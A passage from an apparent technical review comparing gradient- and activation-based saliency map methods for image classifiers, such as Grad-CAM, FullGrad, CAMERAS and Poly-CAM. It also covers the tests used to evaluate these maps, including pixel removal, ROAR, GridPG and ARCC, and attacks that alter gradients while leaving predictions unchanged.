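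Independent evidence mostly concerns the components of these methods. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) compared four attribution methods at hidden layers of ResNets using insertion and deletion. DeepLIFT did best in six of the eight comparisons and integrated gradients in the other two. Both use a baseline, so the results support using one at hidden layers, but the paper did not test nested paths or averages over layers.

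The value that replaces a removed pixel can also favour one type of map. In a linear model, setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the score by $w_ix_i$, which equals its integrated-gradients attribution with a zero baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that if the test adds random noise instead, the best maps for a linear model rank pixels by $w_i$ alone. The IIA and DIX papers set removed pixels to zero, so their rankings might change with another replacement. However, Elisha and colleagues tried blur, noise and other replacements with their own measures, and report that the trends stayed the same.

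## Testing multi-layer maps against single-layer maps

Papers on multi-layer maps usually report that they outperform Grad-CAM, but which method does better, and by how much, depends on the test. In the DenseNet-121 comparison by Wall and colleagues, FullGrad's maps overlapped the object more than Grad-CAM's but scored worse on both insertion and deletion. The comparison also covers LayerCAM and Winsor-CAM, but Wall and colleagues developed Winsor-CAM themselves.

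### What each test measures

Pixel removal measures how a network responds to a damaged image. Classifiers are rarely trained on images with blacked-out or blurred patches, so a drop in the score can come from the missing content or from the unfamiliar damage. The damage also differs between detailed and coarse maps. ROAD (Remove and Debias), a newer version of the test, reduces this problem by filling the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, though the filled image is still artificial.

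ROAR avoids unfamiliar images by training a new classifier on the damaged ones, but it then measures that classifier instead of the original network. Suppose the original network recognizes bicycles by their frames, and a map correctly marks the frames. After ROAR deletes them, the new classifier can learn to use the wheels and remain accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. Deleting pixels can also add information. If a sharp map follows the outline of each bicycle, the missing pixels form a bicycle-shaped hole that the new classifier can recognize. ROAR may therefore underrate the fine detail that many multi-layer methods try to provide.

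Localization scores, such as IoU and the pointing game, are higher when a map marks the object, even if the network did not use the object. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network could classify these images by the cross alone, and a correct map would then mark the cross instead of the tumour.

Parameter randomization can reveal that a map does not depend on the trained weights, as it did for Guided Grad-CAM, but a map that passes can still mark the wrong pixels. The test is also easier to pass for a map that combines layers. Suppose a map is the sum of a deep-layer map and an early-layer map that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If randomization completely changes the deep map but leaves the early one unchanged, the correlation between the old and new sums is 0.5, a clear change even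 though half of the combined map never depended on the trained weights. Researchers could detect this by testing each layer's contribution separately. Poly-CAM, IIA and DIX passed the test as combined maps, and the original FullGrad experiments did not include it.

### Grids with known irrelevant regions

It is easier to recognize a wrong map when part of the image cannot affect the score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built such cases from ImageNet photographs that VGG11 or ResNet18 classified with at least 99 percent confidence. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and computed 2,000 maps per method in each of three settings:

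- **GridPG:** The network processes the whole grid, which contains four different classes. The map for a class should mark the photograph that shows it.
- **DiFull:** Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The other three photographs cannot affect its score.
- **DiPart:** The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head uses only the outputs above its own photograph. The other photographs can affect the score only where receptive fields cross a border.

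The measure is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive part of the attribution at pixel $p$, the score for cell $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cell } i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)}.$$

A uniform map scores 25 percent. In GridPG, a low score does not always mean the map is wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the network's output for the other breed, and a correct map would mark both dogs. In DiFull, other cells cannot affect the output for a class, so any attribution outside that class's cell is wrong.

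For DiFull and DiPart, Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. This distinguishes methods that use local gradients from those that use one weight per channel. If a channel responds equally to both photographs, multiplying each activation by its own gradient puts all the attribution in the correct cell, while Grad-CAM splits it evenly between the two cells and scores 50 percent.

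The results matched this prediction. At the final layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM (which weights channels by the effect of removing them) did worse on DiFull than on GridPG. LayerCAM did not, because it keeps the local gradients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same weakness in Grad-CAM when they tested it on their network, which could not use the bottom of the image.

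Gradient-based methods without averaging were nearly perfect on DiFull at every layer. This result is easy to achieve because a disconnected pixel always has a gradient of zero. A method could pass and still produce noise inside the correct cell, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot be used to evaluate attributions there.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

A Grad-CAM map at the last convolutional layer explains only the classification head, while gradient times input at the pixels explains the whole network, which is much harder. To compare methods fairly, Rao and colleagues split each network into two parts, treated the first as preprocessing, and explained the second in terms of the activations it receives. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the final spatial layer.

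Gradient-based methods did poorly on GridPG at the input, where positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. They improved in later layers, and at the final layer gradient times input and integrated gradients located the classes about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very poorly in early layers. Much of its usual advantage therefore comes from the layer at which researchers apply it.

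The methods agree at the final layer of ResNet18 because only average pooling and one linear layer come after it, so every position in a channel has the same gradient. On GridPG, gradient times activation, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and Grad-CAM therefore have the same positive values, up to a constant factor. Ancona and colleagues had already proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and two related methods are equivalent or nearly so under certain conditions.

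Rao and colleagues also found that blurring can greatly improve a pixel-level map. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the correct cell have attributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and four in another cell have 3, −4, 2 and −3. The correct cell holds 9 of the 14 units of positive attribution, or 64 percent. If blurring replaces each group with its average, the values become 1 and −0.5, and the correct cell's share rises to 100 percent.

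On GridPG with VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also made the two methods more likely to succeed and fail on the same images, raising the rank correlation between their scores from 0.34 to 0.80. On DiFull, blurring lowered the scores slightly because it spread attribution across the cell borders.

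On ResNet18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, and a VGG11 with batch normalization behaved the same way. Batch normalization centres the values around zero, which makes the sign of each contribution nearly arbitrary. The bias terms then indicate whether a contribution supports the class, and gradient times input leaves them out. This may be a reason to include biases in the map, but FullGrad takes absolute values, so its positive and negative terms could not cancel as blurring requires. The study did not test FullGrad or any map combined from several layers.

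These results weaken many claims that several layers are better than one. Comparing FullGrad with last-layer Grad-CAM changes the formula, the depth and the number of layers at once. When FullGrad is compared with the input-gradient, part of its advantage may come from smoothing, because adding enlarged maps from coarse layers smooths the result. A fair control would blur the input-gradient by a similar amount.

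A better test keeps the formula and changes only the number of layers. Rebuffi and colleagues did this in the pointing game, where combining layers improved gradient times activation. The results from Wall and colleagues allow a similar comparison for Grad-CAM, using the last layer alone and a plain average of all layers. These are their scores for correctly classified PASCAL VOC images:

| Network | Insertion, last layer (higher is better) | Insertion, all layers | Deletion, last layer (lower is better) | Deletion, all layers |
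|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.320 | 0.311 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.623 | 0.648 | 0.242 | 0.207 |
| Inception V3 | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.355 | 0.315 |
| VGG-16 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.291 | 0.224 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.364 | 0.419 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.342 | 0.327 |

Using all the layers improved deletion scores in five networks but insertion scores in only two. VGG-16 had the largest changes, with the two scores moving in opposite directions. Deletion scores may have improved partly because blurring favours maps that mark edges. Adding layers to Grad-CAM maps therefore does not consistently make their pixel rankings closer to what the network uses.

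### CAMERAS

A map can also gain detail without any additional layers. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, run the network on several enlarged copies of the image and use only the last convolutional layer:

1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, from 224 to about 1,000 pixels across.
2. Run the network on each copy and leave out any copy for which the predicted class changes.
3. Record the activations of the last convolutional layer and the gradient of the class score at each position.
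4. Resize the activations and gradients to the original image size and average each of them over the copies.
5. Multiply the average gradients by the average activations, add up the channels, set negative totals to zero and rescale the map to the range from 0 to 1.

With $\bar g_k$ and $\bar A_k$ for the averages in channel $k$, the map before rescaling is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar g_k\odot \bar A_k\Big).$$

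Enlarging a 224-pixel image to 1,000 pixels increases the grid in the last layer of a ResNet from 7 by 7 to about 32 by 32. Each unit then covers a smaller part of the scene, since a receptive field 196 pixels wide spans only 44 pixels of the original image. CAMERAS therefore examines the image at several scales, as multi-layer methods do, but always with the class-specific filters of the last layer.

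Averaging over copies also reduces gradient noise, without discarding the differences between positions as Grad-CAM does.

Jalwana and colleagues support the method with a theoretical argument that interpolation is more accurate when the grid is already close to the target size. This would guarantee a better map if every copy produced the same pattern on a finer grid. But enlarging an image also changes what the filters detect, because most classifiers learn from objects within a limited range of sizes. A smaller problem is that the printed algorithm's rule for image sizes adds a larger amount at each step, which would take the seventh copy past 3,000 pixels. The stated maximum suggests that the sizes should be evenly spaced.

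In the pointing game, CAMERAS did much better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and about the same on VGG-16. The table shows the percentage of hits, including those on COCO, a larger set of photographs that usually contain several objects.

| Dataset and method | VGG-16, all images | VGG-16, difficult images | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 82.3 |
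| PASCAL VOC, CAMERAS | 86.2 | 76.2 | 94.2 | 88.8 |
| COCO, Grad-CAM | 54.2 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| COCO, CAMERAS | 55.4 | 50.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |

In the pointing game on the difficult PASCAL VOC images, CAMERAS scores 5 points higher than the combined gradient-times-activation maps of Rebuffi and colleagues on ResNet-50, but 1.2 points lower on VGG-16. The two papers report the same Grad-CAM scores for these images, so their results are probably comparable. A single layer can thus compete with several at finding the object, but the pointing game does not test the fine detail that CAMERAS adds.

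Jalwana and colleagues propose positive map density as a measure of detail. They multiply the image by the map, then divide the resulting probability of the correct class by the map's average value. A map with an average of 0.25 that preserves a probability of 0.8 scores 3.2. On ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20, Grad-CAM 2.33 and NormGrad 1.67. The measure favours compact maps, so it rewards the sharpness that CAMERAS is designed to produce.

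They also used the maps to guide an attack that fools a classifier by slightly changing the pixels. Concentrating the changes in the marked regions reduced their overall size by 56.5 percent on average, and the attack was equally successful on ResNet-50. This suggests that the network is sensitive to those regions, although the pixels that can most easily change a prediction need not be the ones that produced it.

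CAMERAS passed the parameter randomization test on a ResNet, where its maps changed as soon as the last layer's weights were randomized. It needs far more computation than Grad-CAM because it processes copies of the image at several sizes. The largest copy has about 20 times as many pixels as the original, and processing seven evenly spaced sizes takes roughly 60 times as much computation as processing the original alone. The published comparison does not include FullGrad or LayerCAM.

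### ARCC

The combined score ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues introduced together with Refine-CAM, has three components:

- **Coherency** is the correlation between a map and a second map, which the same method produces after multiplying the image by the first.
- **Complexity** is the average value of the map. Lower is better.
- **ROAD** compares the class probability after removing the least important pixels with the probability after removing the most important ones. It averages the difference over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the image.

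ARCC is their harmonic mean, with complexity subtracted from 1:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

ADCC, the measure that ARCC modifies, uses average drop in place of ROAD, and a useless map can score well on it. Take a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except one at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying the image by this map only darkens it. If the class probability does not fall, average drop is perfect. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is also perfect, and its complexity is 0.5. Its ADCC is therefore 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. But almost all its pixels are tied, so its ROAD score should be close to zero. With a ROAD score of 0.02, ARCC would be 0.06, because a harmonic mean is low whenever one component is low.

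On ImageNet photographs, this trivial map had an ADCC score similar to those of real attribution methods, but its ROAD and ARCC scores were low. ARCC changes the ranking mainly by moving such maps to the bottom.

The researchers then measured how well each score correlated with the true quality of a map. ARCC had the highest correlation on their images of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, where true quality is the similarity between the map and the shape's outline. This may be partly because ARCC gives compact maps higher scores and many of the shapes are small. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally.

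ARCC's ranking of real methods depends heavily on the network. On VGG11, DeepLIFT, which works at the pixels, scored highest (0.54), followed by Refine-CAM with ShapleyCAM maps (0.49). ShapleyCAM uses approximate Shapley values as weights. On ResNet18, the same Refine-CAM version led with 0.57, and DeepLIFT scored 0.37. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Refine-CAM with Grad-CAM++ maps led with 0.65, and DeepLIFT scored 0.14.

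Adding maps from deeper layers to the map from the shallowest stage helped LayerCAM less than it helped methods that work poorly in early layers. LayerCAM's score rose from 0.28 to 0.29 on VGG11, from 0.52 to 0.55 on ResNet18 and from 0.58 to 0.64 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

ARCC also has weaknesses. Its coherency component depends on how a method responds to darkened images. Its ROAD component can be negative, which happens when removing pixels rated unimportant harms the prediction more than removing pixels rated important. The harmonic mean is then not meaningful, so a program that computes ARCC needs a separate rule for negative values.

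### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

Even a reliable test can only judge the map of a particular class score, and different scores can produce identical predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $t(x)$ to the scores of all classes. It cancels in the softmax but not in the gradient:

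$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+t(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+t(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}, \qquad \nabla(S_c+t) = \nabla S_c+\nabla t$$

Since $t$ can be any function of the image, the gradient can take almost any form without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret list their own FullGrad paper among the affected works.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on a trained VGG19. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. The probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM highlighted the top-left corner whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a breed of dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because it does not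 affect the training loss.

Grad-CAM's standard formula does not explain why the maps were confined to the corner. It averages the gradient over positions, so the added connection should raise a channel's weight everywhere the channel is active. A method that keeps local gradients, such as HiResCAM, would put the whole change in the corner.

Using more layers does not protect a map from the added function $t$. Because $t$ depends on the last pooling layer, its gradient passes back through every convolutional layer, and FullGrad, DeepMaps, LayerCAM and Winsor-CAM all use these gradients. Completeness does not help either, because the full-gradient terms then add up exactly to $S_c+t$ instead of $S_c$. Score-CAM and Poly-CAM are unaffected because they calculate their weights from the probabilities the network assigns to masked images.

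Gradient-based methods can avoid this manipulation by explaining the probability $p_c$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla S_j\Big).$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so any $\nabla t$ added to all the score gradients cancels. But their gradient becomes very small when the network is almost certain, and the map depends on the competing classes as well as the target. The probability is also not piecewise linear, so a full-gradient decomposition would need an implicit bias for the softmax. Explaining the difference between two class scores, $S_c-S_d$, also cancels $t$ and keeps the ReLU decomposition exact, but the user has to choose the second class.

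Other changes can still affect probability gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe a case in which the gradients of the training loss differ considerably even though the loss values do not.

The manipulation does not show that ordinary networks contain such a function. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary gradient maps look meaningful when training does not require them to. They hypothesize that $e^{S_c(x)}$ roughly estimates how common an image like $x$ is within class $c$. The gradient would then indicate which changes make the image more typical of its class, rather than which changes separate it from other classes. For example, pointed ears are typical of the class "tabby cat" but do not distinguish it from other classes of cat.

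To test the hypothesis, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to make its class scores a better estimate of this kind. The network's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent, but its gradient maps became more structured and did better as explanations. Making the estimate worse had the opposite effect.

Pixel-removal tests that track the class score have the same weakness as the maps, because $t$ can change the measured drop in score without affecting the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy.

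Shifting the input values can also change some maps without changing the predictions. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST networks with identical outputs, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for values from −1 to 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks. The plain gradient gave the same maps for both, as did integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline.

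Maps built only from hidden layers avoid this problem because the two networks have the same hidden activations and gradients. In FullGrad, the shift affects the input term and changes the first layer's biases, but rescaling each channel cancels the change in the biases.

### The methods compared

The table summarizes the main methods for a 224-pixel image. "Exact" means the map's values add up to the class score or to its difference from a baseline.

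| Method | Layers used | Passes needed | Finest grid | Sign | Exact | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last | 1 forward, 1 backward | 14 × 14 in VGG-16 | Non-negative | No | Passes parameter randomization, but can mark a second object that the network did not use |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 20 to 300 of each | Pixels | Signed | Yes, with a baseline | Nearly perfect on DiFull; beat Grad-CAM on GridPG after blurring (VGG11) |
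| CAMERAS | Last, at several image sizes | 7 forward, 7 backward | About 32 × 32 in ResNet-50 | Non-negative | No | 88.8% on difficult images in the pointing game (ResNet-50), compared with 82.3% for Grad-CAM |
| FullGrad | Pixels and all convolutional layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixels | Non-negative | No, only the terms behind the map | Beat Grad-CAM in ROAR on CIFAR-100 |
| DeepMaps | Chosen layers, up to all | 1 forward, 1 backward | Grid of the first layer used | Non-negative | No | Best in pixel removal on VGG-16; no clear lead on ResNet-50 |
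| Combined gradient times activation | Several | 1 forward, 1 backward | Grid of the first layer used | Signed in sums, non-negative in products | No | Up to 2.9 points better than the best single layer in the pointing game |
| Combined LayerCAM | Several | 1 forward, 1 backward | Grid of the first layer used | Non-negative | No | Its developers' localization and segmentation tests |
| Winsor-CAM | All convolutional layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Grid of the largest layer | Non-negative | No | 44.5% IoU with a fixed setting (DenseNet-121), compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM |
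| Poly-CAM | One per grid size | 2,944 masked images in VGG-16 | 224 × 224 in VGG-16 | Non-negative | No | Insertion minus deletion of 0.46, compared with 0.42 for its last-layer map (VGG-16) |
| FG-CAM | Last, traced back to an earlier layer | 1 forward, 1 backward and the tracing step, starting from Grad-CAM | Up to pixels | Non-negative | No | Keeps its score on finer grids, where Grad-CAM's drops sharply |
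| Refine-CAM | A chosen layer and deeper ones | Depends on the base method | Grid of the chosen layer | Non-negative | No | Raised the ARCC of shallow Grad-CAM++ maps from 0.37 to 0.51 (ResNet18) |
| DIX3 | Last three | 1 forward, 30 partial backward | Grid of the first layer used | Signed | No | Led Grad-CAM on all four removal measures by at most 1.6 points (ResNet-101) |
| IIA3 | Pixels and last two layers | 10 full forward, 100 partial forward, 1,000 partial backward | 7 × 7 in ResNet-101 | Signed | No | 53.7% IoU on PASCAL VOC (ResNet-101), compared with 49.4% for Grad-CAM |
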